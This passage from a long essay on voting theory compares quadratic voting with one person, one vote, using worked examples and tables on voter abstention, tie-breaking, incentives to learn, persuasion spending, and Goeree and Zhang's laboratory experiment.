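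The simple formula also ignores what a voter could infer from a close vote about other people's evidence.

### Why a poorly informed voter may abstain

Suppose a resident whose signal is right 60% of the time thinks it equally likely that two or three engineers will vote. Each engineer is right 90% of the time, everyone has one free vote, and a coin toss settles ties.

If two engineers vote and disagree, her vote breaks the tie. This helps the town, since she is right more than half the time. If three engineers vote, she can affect the result only when they split two to one and she votes with the minority, which creates a tie. But the majority in such a split is right nine times out of ten, so she usually endangers a correct decision.

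| Engineers voting | Town's accuracy if she abstains | Town's accuracy if she votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| Three | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Average | 93.6% | 92.5% |

She should therefore abstain, although voting costs her nothing and her opinion is better than a guess. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996) named this problem in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated what the item is worth. In their model, a substantial part of the electorate abstains even though every abstainer would rather vote for one candidate than for the other. A comment by Fey and Kim (2000) corrected an error in the paper. Experimenters have since tested the prediction in the laboratory.

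This kind of abstention resembles underspending but has a different cause. The resident abstains because her neighbors know more and share her goal. If they had a different goal, their knowledge would give her no reason to leave the decision to them.

McMurray shows that the argument does not limit voting to the best experts, even in a large election, where any voter can expect thousands of people to know more than she does. In his model, accuracies range continuously from 50% to 100%, and each citizen knows her own. Voting is free, and in equilibrium citizens vote only if their accuracy is above a cutoff. As the electorate grows, the cutoff settles at a moderate level instead of rising toward 100%.

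It does so because a voter needs to consider only ties and one-vote margins. Let m be the average accuracy of those who vote. In a large electorate, the better policy is √(m/(1 − m)) times as likely to lead by one vote as to tie. The evidence that she would be making a mistake therefore stops growing, and a citizen at the cutoff c satisfies

c/(1 − c) = √(m/(1 − m)).

If accuracies are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the cutoff is about 71% and about 59% of citizens vote. Some of these voters know less than the average citizen, whose accuracy is 75%. In the example with the engineers, the resident should vote if her accuracy is above about 67%, which is well below theirs.

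McMurray also proves that the equilibrium level of participation is best for the group. Discouraging voters just above the cutoff would lose useful evidence. Compelling everyone to vote would hide the information in people's decisions to take part, since those who choose to vote tend to know more. When one citizen becomes better informed, she is more willing to vote, but others are more willing to leave the decision to her.

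These results depend on voters largely sharing a goal. McMurray thinks this is plausible because most people want peace, economic stability and less crime. An earlier model by Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicts that when voters also have private interests, abstention declines in large electorates, because people trust others to supply the evidence and increasingly vote for what suits them personally.

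Under one person, one vote, a voter who is right 72% of the time counts as much as one who is right 99% of the time. This is a defect even with the best turnout. Quadratic voting would let the two cast different numbers of votes.

### Weyl's argument for quadratic voting

Weyl argued in 2015 that quadratic voting should pool information better than one person, one vote. He started from a result that Andrew McLennan published in 1998. When voters share a goal, the combination of individual choices that gives the group its best chance of being right is always an equilibrium. No voter can improve on it by changing her own choice, because any change that was better for her would be better for everyone, so the original combination would not have been the best. Quadratic voting gives people more ways to vote, so its best equilibrium should be better than that of one person, one vote whenever some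 signals are stronger than others. Liang (2021), in *A Study of Quadratic Voting*, credits Posner and Weyl with a 2017 proof that quadratic voting is better under purely common interests.

The argument does not rule out worse equilibria. Another problem is that voters share the goal but pay for their own votes. The town's choice depends only on the ratios between their votes, so if everyone bought half as many, the choice would be the same and would cost a quarter as much. Each voter can usually buy slightly fewer votes without changing who outvotes whom. If everyone keeps doing this, there may be no equilibrium.

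Weyl recognized this problem. He expected it to disappear under Lalley and Weyl's assumption that a very narrow lead brings only part of a victory, although small groups might then lose some accuracy. He had not worked out the details.

Voice credits can also avoid the problem. If the credits expire and voters share the same goals on every issue, nobody gains by leaving credits unspent, and McLennan's argument applies directly. But the squared price then has no special advantage, because voters could choose the same ratios of votes if each vote cost one credit. A shared goal is therefore a reason to let people cast different numbers of votes, but not to charge the square of that number.

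#### Private and shared effects together

The squared price matters more when a proposal has both private and shared effects. In Weyl's example, put into dollars, a proposal brings each resident a personal gain or loss of $100, with equal probability. It also brings all residents the same shared effect, either a gain or a loss of $100 each. A resident's total stake is $200, zero or −$200. The personal effects roughly cancel in a large town, so the town should pass the proposal if the shared effect is a gain. Suppose each resident knows her personal effect and has a signal about the shared effect that is right 60% of the time.

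Under one person, one vote, a resident with a personal gain cannot end up worse off if the proposal passes, so she votes for it regardless of her signal. By the same reasoning, a resident with a personal loss votes against it. The votes therefore reflect none of the residents' evidence about the shared effect, and the result is no better than a coin toss.

Under quadratic voting, the signal changes how many votes each resident buys.

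| Personal effect | Signal suggests a shared gain | Signal suggests a shared loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 gain | Perceived stake of $120 | Perceived stake of $80 |
| $100 loss | Perceived stake of −$80 | Perceived stake of −$120 |

No resident changes sides, but more signals are right than wrong, so perceived stakes favor the right choice by an average of $4 per person. If everyone acts on the same p, the town chooses correctly about 89% of the time with 1,000 residents and almost always with 10,000. Under the ordinary rule, information can affect the result only through people who are close enough to indifferent to switch sides, and this example has none.

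Weyl also took into account that other people's votes already reflect much of the evidence. In his solution, each voter gives her signal less weight, relative to her personal stake, as the electorate grows. If the electorate grows a thousandfold, the weight falls to a tenth. Because there are a thousand times as many signals, their combined effect still grows 100 times as large. The random imbalance in personal stakes grows only about 32 times as large, so the evidence prevails.

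None of this is a proof. Elsewhere in the working paper, Weyl numbered his claims and conjectures and stated how confident he was in them, but his remarks on common values include none of these. He called the equilibrium in the example a conjecture and said that the general model had been hard to analyze.

The example also gives the shared effect only two possible values, but the calculation treats it as if it followed a bell curve, which makes close votes much more common. With two values, a near tie in a very large town would be so unlikely that residents would buy almost no votes, and one person could buy the result cheaply. Weyl's reason for expecting small adjustments to carry information is convincing, but he did not show that they would do so in equilibrium.

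### When the less informed voter decides

Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance*. They had in mind online platforms whose users vote with digital tokens. For example, users of the platform behind the cryptocurrency DAI vote on which assets to accept as collateral.

In their model, voter i receives a benefit uᵢ if the group picks the better option and nothing otherwise. She has a signal with accuracy qᵢ of at least 50% and buys a whole number of votes. Under linear voting, each vote costs 1. The payments go back to the group, so the group as a whole does better under a voting rule that makes the right choice more likely. A tie always goes to the worse option. Benhaim and colleagues borrow this assumption from cryptography, where researchers often plan for an attacker who could easily tip a tie.

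Suppose there are only two voters, an engineer with 85% accuracy and her neighbor with 70%, and each would receive $20 if the right option wins. If the engineer casts one vote and the neighbor abstains, neither wants to change. The engineer would lose an expected $17 by abstaining, since a tie at zero votes goes to the worse option. The neighbor could only lower the group's accuracy by voting.

But suppose that the neighbor has cast one vote and the engineer has abstained. The table shows what she can do about it.

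| Engineer's votes | Chance of the right choice | Expected benefit to her | Net of cost, quadratic voting | Net of cost, linear voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | $14.00 | $14.00 | $14.00 |
| 1, if a tie goes to the worse option | 59.5% | $11.90 | $10.90 | $10.90 |
| 1, if a coin toss settles ties | 77.5% | $15.50 | $14.50 | $14.50 |
| 2 | 85% | $17.00 | $13.00 | $15.00 |

The better informed voter needs two votes to outvote her neighbor, which would raise her expected benefit by $3. Under linear voting they cost $2, so she buys them. Her neighbor's vote then has no effect, so he stops voting, and she needs only one vote to decide. Under quadratic voting two votes cost $4, so she leaves the decision to him. Quadratic voting allows an equilibrium in which the less informed voter decides, while linear voting does not.

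More generally, this difference arises when the engineer's benefit times the gap in accuracy is between 2 and 4. With $20 at stake, the gap has to be between 10 and 20 percentage points. Under either rule, she accepts her neighbor's decision if the gap is smaller and outvotes him if it is larger. With two voters, every equilibrium under linear voting is also one under quadratic voting, so quadratic voting can differ only by adding a worse equilibrium.

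*Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* attributes the problem to the rising price of votes, which can discourage better-informed people from conveying what they know. But the better equilibrium, in which the engineer decides, exists under both rules. Before refunds, it leaves her with $16 instead of $14 and her neighbor with $17 instead of $13. Both prefer it, so a short conversation beforehand should be enough for them to reach it. The example shows only that quadratic voting can leave the decision to the wrong person.

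#### What happens if ties are fair

The result does not hold when ties go to the better option half the time, although Benhaim and colleagues argue in their appendix that it holds under other tie-breaking rules.

If a fair coin flip breaks ties, the engineer can buy one vote, which costs less than outvoting her neighbor and creates a tie whenever they disagree. This raises the group's accuracy from 70% to 77.5%, which is worth $1.50 to her, and it costs $1 under either rule. The neighbor then does better to abstain, because his vote lowers the group's accuracy and costs him money. The only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the engineer decides.

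The same is true for other stakes and accuracies. Forcing a tie gains her half as much as outvoting him would, so it is worth more than its $1 cost whenever outvoting him is worth more than $2. She would outvote him under linear voting in exactly the same cases. She therefore accepts her neighbor's decision under quadratic voting only when she would also accept it under linear voting, so there is no longer a range in which quadratic voting does worse.

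Lemma 9 in the appendix correctly includes the option of forcing a tie. In the proof of Lemma 10, however, Benhaim and colleagues check only whether the engineer would outvote her neighbor, so they find a range that their earlier condition excludes. Lemma 14 covers ties that go to the better option with any probability τ, and Lemma 15 keeps the condition about forcing a tie. But the corollary drawn from Lemma 15, that quadratic voting can be worse for any τ, holds only when τ is less than one half. In the example with $20 at stake, the bad equilibrium exists only for τ up to about 0.43.

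Assuming that ties go to the worse option is reasonable for a platform guarding against an attacker, but it poorly describes a town meeting that breaks ties by tossing a coin, or one that keeps the status quo when the status quo is as likely to be right as wrong.

The example also depends on votes coming in whole numbers. If the engineer could buy 1.1 votes, she could outvote her neighbor for $1.21. Her neighbor could also have started with a much smaller purchase, which would bring back the trimming problem that Weyl described. Whole votes are common in practice, but Lalley and Weyl's theorem about private values relies on fractional votes.

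#### Larger groups

Benhaim and colleagues find a similar bad equilibrium with three voters, who each gain 125 from a correct decision and have accuracies of 97%, 95% and 88%. If each casts one vote, the majority is right 98.9% of the time, and this is an equilibrium under both rules. Quadratic voting also has an equilibrium in which only the voter with 95% accuracy votes. The most accurate voter would gain 2.5 by outvoting the 95% voter, which is enough to justify the linear price of 2 but not the quadratic price of 4. Here too, the bad equilibrium would disappear if ties were broken fairly, because the most accurate voter could force a tie for 1 and gain 1.25.

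Benhaim and colleagues also compare both rules with compulsory one person, one vote. With three voters, neither rule can do better than this unless the best-informed voter is more accurate than the majority. That requires her log-odds weight to exceed the other two combined, as the geologist's does. If all three are equally accurate, buying votes cannot help. In the geologist's case, the group could also reach 90% accuracy without buying votes if voting were voluntary and her neighbors abstained.

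For large groups, the results depend on whether people have to vote. If everyone must cast at least one vote but no more than some fixed number, and everyone's accuracy exceeds 50% by at least some fixed margin, the group's chance of choosing correctly approaches 100% as the group grows. If people may abstain and must pay for each vote, again with a cap on votes per person, the number who vote in equilibrium stays below a limit that does not depend on the group's size. This is because each additional voter makes it less likely that one more vote will change the outcome, while the first vote still costs 1.

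Suppose each member of a group has $20 at stake and a 60% chance of picking the better option. If ties go to the worse option, at most 29 people can cast one vote each in equilibrium, because with 31 voters a vote would be worth only 94 cents to the person casting it, less than the $1 it costs. The 29 voters choose correctly about 86% of the time, however large the group is. If a coin flip decides ties, even three voters are too many, because each vote would be worth only 96 cents. One person then decides alone and is right 60% of the time.

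This failure affects linear and quadratic voting alike, because a first vote costs the same under both. Knowledge is a public good in these examples because everyone benefits from an informed decision, but each voter has to pay to contribute to it. Weyl's more hopeful argument assumes fractional votes, which would let people contribute for a tiny payment. Benhaim and colleagues show that this argument cannot simply be carried over to a system with whole votes and a real price for the first one, though they do not refute the argument itself.

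### Goals that voters only partly share

The experts in these examples want what everyone else wants. Liang examines a case where they don't, a vote on a measure to prevent corruption. Suppose officials may have an opportunity to steal $1,000 in total, the theft would cost taxpayers $2,000, and the measure would prevent it at no cost. Officials know whether the opportunity exists. Taxpayers know only that there is a 40% chance that it does.

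The taxpayers' perceived stakes total $800. If the opportunity for theft exists, the officials have $1,000 at stake and are likely to block the measure. The measure is likely to pass when there is no theft to prevent, because the officials then have nothing to lose. Under one person, one vote, it always passes because the taxpayers outnumber the officials. Liang shows that quadratic voting is less than 50% efficient in such cases, on a scale where 0% means always making the worst choice, and that a larger population does not help. The problem arises whenever the taxpayers' loss per stolen dollar, times the probability of corruption, is less than 1. In the harbor wall vote, too, a small group that knew its stakes outvoted a larger group that did not.

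Liang then gives the measure a cost, so that officials and taxpayers both want to avoid it when it is unnecessary. The numbers are loosely based on road building in rural Indonesia. A village of 2,500 voters, seven of them officials, decides whether to spend $500 on extra audits. There is a 50% chance that the officials can steal $763, which would reduce the road's value by $1,969.

Liang reports three equilibria. In two of them, the village almost always pays for audits when the officials have no chance to steal and almost never when they have one. Efficiency in these two is 0.1% or less, compared with about 59% for always auditing and 41% for never auditing. In the third, the village hardly ever audits, and efficiency is about 41%.

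Taxpayers in the worst equilibria are acting rationally. In one of them, the audit is certain to pass if the officials cannot steal, so a taxpayer's vote can change the result only if the officials can steal. She therefore buys votes as though corruption were certain. She reasons like the resident who abstains because her vote would matter only when she was wrong, but here that reasoning leads taxpayers to pay for audits they do not need. Liang chose the accuracy of the vote count partly to make such an equilibrium exist, so the example shows that it can occur but does not estimate how often it would.

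The officials know when an audit would be a waste, but they can't credibly tell the taxpayers, because they oppose the audit whether or not they can steal. Quadratic voting gives them no separate way to report what they know, unlike the two-stage scheme in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024), which collects forecasts before people vote.

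## Whether quadratic voting gives people reason to learn

The taxpayers in Liang's village did not know whether their officials could steal, but some could have asked to see the accounts. Whether voters make that effort depends partly on what the knowledge would be worth to them.

Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that learning about the issues is worth very little to a voter in a large election. Learning takes time, and what she learns affects the outcome only if her one vote does. Economists call the decision not to learn "rational ignorance." The same person may spend weeks comparing apartments, because that choice settles where she lives. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* uses this contrast to argue for decentralized government, since people have much more reason to inform themselves when they choose which town to live in than when they vote in a town's elections.

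The theory covers only ignorance that people choose. Someone who has never heard of a zoning rule has not considered whether it is worth reading, so a greater reward for knowledge would not lead her to read it.

### What a signal is worth

Suppose a voter has $1,000 to gain or lose from a proposal and thinks gain and loss equally likely. A little reading would give her a signal that is right 60% of the time. Before she reads, her perceived stake is zero, so a vote is worth nothing to her. After she reads, her perceived stake is $200. The table shows what the signal is worth if p, the chance that one vote decides the result, is one in 10,000 under both rules.

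| | One person, one vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Votes she casts | 1 | 0.01 |
| Expected benefit | $0.02 | $0.0002 |
| Payment | None | $0.0001 |
| Value of the signal | $0.02 | $0.0001 |

If b is her perceived stake after learning, the signal is worth pb under one person, one vote and p²b²/4 under quadratic voting. Because b is squared under quadratic voting, a weak signal is worth even less relative to a strong one. A signal that is always right would be worth 5 times as much as the 60% signal under one person, one vote, but 25 times as much under quadratic voting.

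The two-hundredfold gap in the table is misleading because p may differ between the two rules. If people buy small fractions of a vote, the totals are small, and one more whole vote is more likely to change the result.

With a million evenly divided voters who each have a perceived stake of $200, p is about 1 in 2,500 under one person, one vote, and the signal is worth 8 cents. Under quadratic voting, by an approximate calculation, each voter buys a fifth of a vote, which raises p to about 1 in 500 and makes the signal worth 4 cents. Voters have the same influence under both rules, but under quadratic voting they have to pay for it, which halves the benefit.

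A voter whose stake differs from her neighbors' is in a different position. The next table adds one voter to the same million. She starts out equally likely to be on either side and could learn which side she is on.

| Her perceived stake after learning | Value of learning, one person, one vote | Value of learning, quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.008 | $0.0004 |
| $200 | $0.08 | $0.04 |
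| $400 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| $2,000 | $0.80 | $4.00 |

In an evenly balanced election, quadratic voting gives a voter more reason to learn only if her perceived stake would be more than twice the standard deviation of everyone's perceived stakes. It gives most other people less reason. Even the voter in the last row would gain only $4, too little to justify an evening's study.

When one side clearly has more at stake, an ordinary voter gains almost nothing under either rule from knowing which side she is on. If each of a million supporters buys a ten-thousandth of a vote, just enough in total to deter an extremist, each pays a hundred-millionth of a dollar, and her net gain from that knowledge is at most that much.

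The sums are bigger in small groups with enormous stakes. Posner and Weyl imagine a bill that would bring one person $99 million and cost 99 others $1 million each. They put p, the chance that one more vote changes the outcome, at roughly 0.004%, so each opponent buys 22 votes for about $500. If one of the 99 had first thought the bill equally likely to help or harm her by $1 million, learning that it would harm her would gain her about $500, after paying for her votes. Under one person, one vote, she would gain nothing from learning this, because the other 98 would defeat the bill without her.

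### The case for specialization

Posner has another reason to expect better-informed votes. Some readers of *Radical Markets*, the book in which he and Weyl promoted quadratic voting, doubted that ordinary people could cope with all the thinking it required. In *Radical Markets and Cognitive Load*, Posner replies that voters are already expected to be informed about everything under the existing system, and that "nearly all of us duck this load by remaining massively ill-informed". Under quadratic voting, someone immersed in her local school board could trade influence over the presidency for more influence over the board, which Posner compares to the division of labor.

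His argument is mainly about saving effort. People learn more only if they put some of the time they save into the issues they keep.

A fixed budget of voice credits gives voters some reason to learn about one issue well, but less reason to study another. Suppose a voter has 100 credits and $1,000 at stake in each of two proposals, with the same p for both, and at first knows nothing about either. If she learns which way one of them would affect her, she casts 10 votes on it. If she then learns about the other as well, she casts 7.1 votes on each, and her expected benefit rises by only 41%. Under one person, one vote, learning about the second proposal would double her expected benefit.

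Specialists also gain when other people don't vote on their issue. If a large electorate split into ten equal groups and each put all its credits on a different issue, a tenth as many people would vote on each one. A specialist would then be about 3.2 times as likely to decide a close result as if everyone had voted on every issue with equal weight. But specialists would gain in the same way under the ordinary rule if people left unfamiliar questions blank. The gain from credits comes from drawing away people who would otherwise vote on issues they do not understand.

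In an interview published as *Glen Weyl on radical institutional reforms* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Wiblin raised the problem of rational ignorance, saying that a voter remains a tiny part of a large total however many credits she spends on an issue. Weyl answered that almost every social class contains an "issue public" for each issue, a group that cares about and understands it. This group includes most people among the wealthy, but in other classes it is often small, and its members' uninformed neighbors drown them out. Weyl gave the example of a working-class voter who knows tax policy from a job in a tax office.

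Weyl added that wealthy people who know about everything cannot spend heavily on everything. Someone with 100 credits who is equally concerned and informed about ten issues casts 3.2 votes on each, or 32 in all, while someone who knows about only one casts 10 votes on it. The first person casts 3.2 times as many informed votes as the second, compared with ten times as many under one person, one vote.

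This is a good argument that quadratic voting would give more weight to knowledge people already have, but it does not address Wiblin's point about their reason to acquire knowledge.

Wiblin also suggested that learning might make people less certain. Suppose a voter felt sure that a proposal would gain her $1,000, then read further and found that she had a 60% chance of gaining that amount and a 40% chance of losing it. She would buy only a fifth as many votes. Her vote would be better informed but have less influence, unless equally confident people on the other side had done the same reading. Weyl replied that, in surveys, people who know more about an issue tend to express stronger views.

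### Attention under the ordinary rule

People with more at stake have more reason to learn under one person, one vote too, and this gives them extra influence even though each casts a single vote. *Voter Attention and Distributive Politics* (Heese, 2020) works out how much extra influence they gain.

In a version of Heese's simplest example, a town votes on a new bus route. The route will help one side of town and hurt the other, and at first nobody knows which. Sixty percent of voters live in the north and have $10 each at stake, while the other 40% live in the south and have $100 each at stake. Anyone can pay to find out whom the route would help.

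If finding out is free, everyone does so and the northern majority wins. If it costs too much, nobody finds out, and the result doesn't depend on the facts. At some costs in between, only southerners find it worthwhile. They all vote for what suits them, the northerners split evenly because they are guessing, and the south wins by 70% to 30%. This is the efficient outcome, since the south has almost seven times as much at stake in total.

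In a large town that splits 70 to 30, a voter has almost no chance of deciding the outcome, so this works only if the information is nearly free. Heese's full model addresses this by letting each voter choose how accurate her signal will be. For small x, the cost of a signal that is right with probability ½ + x is proportional to x raised to some power d. When d is large, the first small improvement on a guess costs almost nothing.

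A larger stake then leads a voter who learns to choose a more accurate signal, and it makes learning worthwhile for people who already lean slightly to one side as well. Each effect grows with the stake to the power 1/(d − 1), so together they give voters a weight that grows with the stake to the power 2/(d − 1).

| Power d in the cost of accuracy | A voter's weight grows with | $10 voters who match one $100 voter |
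|---|---|---|
| Just above 3 | the stake, almost in proportion | 10 |
| 5 | the square root of the stake | 3.2 |
| 11 | the fifth root of the stake | 1.6 |
| Very large | nothing: all weights are equal | 1 |

In the first row, ordinary voting weighs stakes almost exactly as quadratic voting does when everyone knows her own stake, a comparison Heese draws with Lalley and Weyl's theorem. As information gets easier to get, everyone learns enough to vote for what suits her, and the majority wins again. The total effort voters put into learning shrinks toward zero in large electorates, so it does not cancel the benefit of weighing stakes.

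These results hold only under certain conditions. If d is below 3, learning has almost no effect in a large electorate, and the side that most people initially favored wins whatever the facts are. The same outcome is also possible when d is above 3, because people who expect a lopsided result have no reason to learn, and the result stays lopsided because they don't. The outcome also matches total stakes only if the voters who learn have stakes typical of their side.

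Learning must also be equally easy for everyone. In Heese's model, a voter who finds learning twice as hard counts the same as one with half the stake. Heese gives the example of older people who care a lot about health policy but have trouble using online sources. They may lose a vote even when they have more at stake than their opponents. Outsiders can exploit this by making it harder for a group to learn, much as Ford fears they would exploit distraction under quadratic voting. If a campaign floods a group with irrelevant material and half its members learn nothing useful as a result, the group loses at least half its weight.

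Heese also suggests that the possibility of learning could change Fernandez and Rodrik's conclusion about trade reform. In their model, workers vote down a reform because none of them knows whether she would gain, but some might find out if they could.

### What the squared price adds

The weights in Heese's model come entirely from learning, so they don't reflect the stakes of people who already know which side they are on. Everyone in the park example knows her stake, and the supporters still lose under the ordinary rule. Heese's result about total stakes assumes that no voters are certain of their side from the start, or that the stakes of those who are certain cancel out. Quadratic voting gives voters who are certain a weight that matches their stakes.

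If people know their stakes, quadratic voting gives 100 people with $100 each at stake the same combined weight as one person with $10,000 at stake. Learning gives the 100 people ten times the weight of the one person if the cost of accuracy rises with the fifth power of accuracy. Heese proves more generally that a group loses power as the stakes within it become more unequal.

But when voters do have to learn, quadratic voting counts a large stake more than once. A voter with more at stake buys more votes at any given level of accuracy. She also has more reason to become accurate. Greater accuracy raises her perceived stake, so she buys still more votes, and it makes those votes more likely to be right.

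A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every voter starts at even odds, p is the same for all of them, and each chooses her accuracy, x, at a cost proportional to x^d. Under one person, one vote, x is proportional to the stake raised to the power 1/(d − 1), and a voter's influence is proportional to x. Under quadratic voting, x is proportional to the stake raised to the power 2/(d − 2), and her influence is proportional to the stake times x^2. An efficient rule would give a voter with ten times the stake ten times the influence.

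| Power d | Influence of a tenfold stake, one person, one vote | Influence of a tenfold stake, quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 times | 215 times |
| 7 | 1.5 times | 63 times |
| 11 | 1.3 times | 28 times |
| Very large | 1 time | 10 times |

The figures for one person, one vote are lower than in Heese's model because everyone in this model learns something, so a larger stake does not increase the number of people who learn.

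When d is 5, one voter with $1,000 at stake has as much influence under quadratic voting as 215 voters with $100 each, although together they have more than 21 times as much at stake. This favors large stakes even more than if everyone knew their own stake and the price of votes rose with the power 1.5 instead of 2. One person, one vote gives large stakes too little weight, but by this measure its error is smaller than quadratic voting's until d reaches about 6.8. The calculation also ignores a limit on how much quadratic voting overweights large stakes, which is that voters cannot become more than fully informed. Quadratic voting works best when information is easy enough to get that people with small stakes can learn roughly as much as people with large ones.

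### Small costs and organized groups

Even reading a leaflet takes a few minutes, which discourages people with small stakes most. Goodman and Porter make a similar point about the cost of voting. In their example, 200 people would each lose $1.01 and one would gain $100. The $1 cost they assume would keep the opponents from voting under both rules, but a smaller cost would support their conclusion.

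Taking part is worth about 4 cents to each opponent under one person, one vote, but only 0.04 cents under quadratic voting, because she would buy just a fiftieth of a vote. If taking part costs each opponent an amount between these two, such as 1 cent, the opponents vote under one person, one vote and defeat the proposal, but stay home under quadratic voting and let it pass. This assumes that p is fixed. If all the opponents did stay home, p would rise, because any one of them could then defeat the proposal for a few dollars at most. Still, small costs of voting or learning are more likely to keep people with small stakes from voting under quadratic voting than under one person, one vote.

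Organized groups can spread these costs. A trade association with 500 member firms can commission a $5,000 study of a regulation for $10 a firm. Goodman and Porter expect quadratic voting to increase the return on being organized.

A group that informs its members also knows who they are, which makes it easier for them to pool their money. Goodman and Porter add three people to the $100 supporter's side, each of whom would gain $1. Acting alone, she spends $4 on 2 votes, but if she splits the $4 equally among the four of them, they can buy 4 votes. The group would then lose by 4.00 votes to 4.04, not win by 4.06 to 4.0 as Goodman and Porter say, but another 8 cents would reverse the result, and she would gladly pay it.

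#### Buying votes and buying opinions

People can also spend money to change what others believe. Posner and Weyl expect quadratic voting to reduce such spending. They calculate that Silvio Berlusconi, the media owner who became prime minister of Italy, could have bought 50,000 votes with €2.5 billion, about half of his fortune. That is less than 0.2% of the votes in an Italian general election, and he had far more influence through the media. Under quadratic voting, they argue, rich candidates would buy votes with the money they now spend on advertising, and the payments would go back to the public.

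Goodman and Porter argue that rich people would both buy votes and spend money persuading others. The first votes are cheap, so everyone buys some. But each additional vote costs more, so for a large spender, a dollar of persuasion eventually brings in more votes than a dollar spent on her own. Suppose that persuasion brings in one vote for every $20. A supporter with $25 should spend all of it on her own votes, because the fifth costs only $9. A supporter with $10,000 could buy 100 votes for herself, but she does better to buy 10 for $100 and spend the other $9,900 on persuasion, which brings in 495 more.

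Beyond the first $100, she is in effect buying votes at a flat $20 each, as she would under linear voting. The squared price limits how many votes she can cast herself but not how many she can obtain through others.

Posner and Weyl's own figures support this objection. The last of Berlusconi's 50,000 votes would have cost him about €100,000. Even if each person he won over through advertising bought only a hundredth of a vote, advertising would have been cheaper than buying that last vote himself, as long as it cost less than €1,000 per person won over.

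Rich people can already pay for persuasion under one person, one vote, but quadratic voting would change which kind is worth paying for. Under the ordinary rule, a campaign gains nothing by making a committed supporter care twice as much, unless she would otherwise have stayed home. Under quadratic voting she would buy twice as many votes, so campaigns would have more reason to exaggerate what is at stake. Rich people could still buy advertising even if voice credits kept them from buying votes directly.

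Goodman and Porter conclude that quadratic voting's effect on policy depends on who already has too much influence. They expect it to make policy worse where government contractors, protected industries or labor unions are powerful, and better where a minority with a lot at stake, such as gay voters, has too little say.

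## What experiments and real votes show

The most direct way to test the prediction that votes are proportional to stakes is to tell people exactly what they stand to gain or lose and then count the votes they buy. Goeree and Zhang (2016) did this in *One Man, One Bid* with 250 people recruited at two universities in Zürich.

### Stakes that the experimenter assigns

Goeree and Zhang formed ten groups of three and twenty groups of eleven. In every round, a computer told each person which of two options to prefer and gave her a value of either 10 or 70 points. Three-quarters of the values were 10. She gained her value if her option won and lost the same amount if it did not, so her stake, the difference between winning and losing, was 20 or 140 points. She could buy from 0 to 10 whole votes, and she received a refund equal to the average of what the others paid.

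In half of the groups of eleven, b votes cost b²/3 points and each vote raised the buyer's chance of winning by about 1/30. A vote was therefore worth about 4.7 points to someone with the large stake and 0.67 to someone with the small one. An additional vote cost about 2b/3 points, so their best purchases were 7 votes and 1 vote. The other groups of eleven and all the groups of three paid twice as much for the same number of votes. The theory then predicts purchases of 5 votes and 1 vote, because the amount each vote adds to the chance of winning is not constant over the range of purchases.

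| Group size and price | Predicted votes, large and small stakes | Predicted efficiency, one person, one vote | Observed efficiency, quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, high price | 5 and 1 | 78.6% | 93.0% |
| Eleven, low price | 7 and 1 | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| Eleven, high price | 5 and 1 | 71.2% | 89.1% |

On this scale, a group that always picks the efficient option scores 100%, one that decides by coin toss scores zero, and one that always picks the inefficient option scores −100%.

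Each group used both rules for 20 rounds and then chose one of them for 20 more. The observed figures come from the later rounds of the groups that chose quadratic voting. Goeree and Zhang compared them with how one person, one vote would do if nobody voted for the wrong option by mistake. Quadratic voting also did better in the earlier rounds, when every group used both rules, so the result does not depend only on which groups chose to keep it.

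The improvement came from the rounds in which a majority with small stakes faced a minority with more at stake in total. One person, one vote always produces the wrong result in these rounds and scores −100%. In groups of eleven, quadratic voting scored 43% at the low price and 55% at the high price. When the majority also had more at stake, quadratic voting scored above 90%, slightly below the perfect score of one person, one vote.

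#### Votes rose with stakes, but not in proportion

People with large stakes bought more votes, but the difference was smaller than the theory predicts. In groups of three, they bought 4.39 votes on average and people with small stakes bought 1.61, a ratio of 2.7. The predicted ratio was 5, and the stakes differed by a factor of seven.

This was still enough to get most decisions right in so small a group. One person with a large stake should beat two with small stakes, because her 140 points are more than their combined 40. If each person buys the average number of votes for their stake, she wins by 4.39 votes to 3.22.

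At the high price, people with large and small stakes spent about the same fraction of their value on votes. Kaplow and Kominers feared this habit, which makes votes grow only with the square root of the stake. The square root of seven is about 2.6, very close to the ratio in the groups of three.

When the price was halved in groups of eleven, both small and large buyers bought more votes, although the theory predicts that small purchases would stay at one vote and only large ones would rise. Goeree and Zhang conclude that people mainly considered what the votes cost and thought less about their chance of deciding the result.

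The experiment's design may explain part of the overbuying by people with small stakes. Their best purchase was one vote, the smallest amount above zero, so most of the mistakes they could make involved buying too many. Goeree and Zhang fitted a model in which people choose with some randomness and overestimate their chance of deciding the result. It predicts both the overbuying by people with small stakes and the underbuying by people with large ones.

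The uneven ratio reduced efficiency less than the variation in how many votes people with the same stake bought. Goeree and Zhang calculate that efficiency in the groups of eleven would have been at least 96% if everyone had bought the average number of votes for her stake. Actual efficiency was 84.8% and 89.1%.

Weyl's formula for random errors gives a rough idea of how large this variation was. In a large electorate with balanced stakes, errors with a standard deviation of about 50% to 60% would produce the same losses. With the stakes in this experiment, the standard deviation would have to reach 104% before one person, one vote did as well as quadratic voting. Quadratic voting therefore had a comfortable margin, at least among people who had 20 rounds of practice.

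#### Who gained

People with small stakes earned more under quadratic voting than under the ordinary rule, in groups of three and groups of eleven. People with large stakes also gained in groups of three. In groups of eleven, they broke even when the price of votes was low and lost slightly when it was high, because they paid for many votes and the other members received the refunds. This somewhat eases the worry that buying votes would benefit only people who care intensely.

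When groups chose a rule for the later rounds, 18 of the 20 groups of eleven picked quadratic voting, but only 4 of the 10 groups of three did. Some participants complained that a person could buy no votes and still collect a refund, which is easier to notice in a group of three. In the groups of three, all members wanted the same option in about a quarter of the rounds, so any votes they bought were unnecessary.

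Everyone in this experiment knew their own stake but still made sizable errors in turning it into votes. The results cannot show how people vote when they are unsure whether they would gain or lose.

### Taxpayers who do not know what an audit is worth

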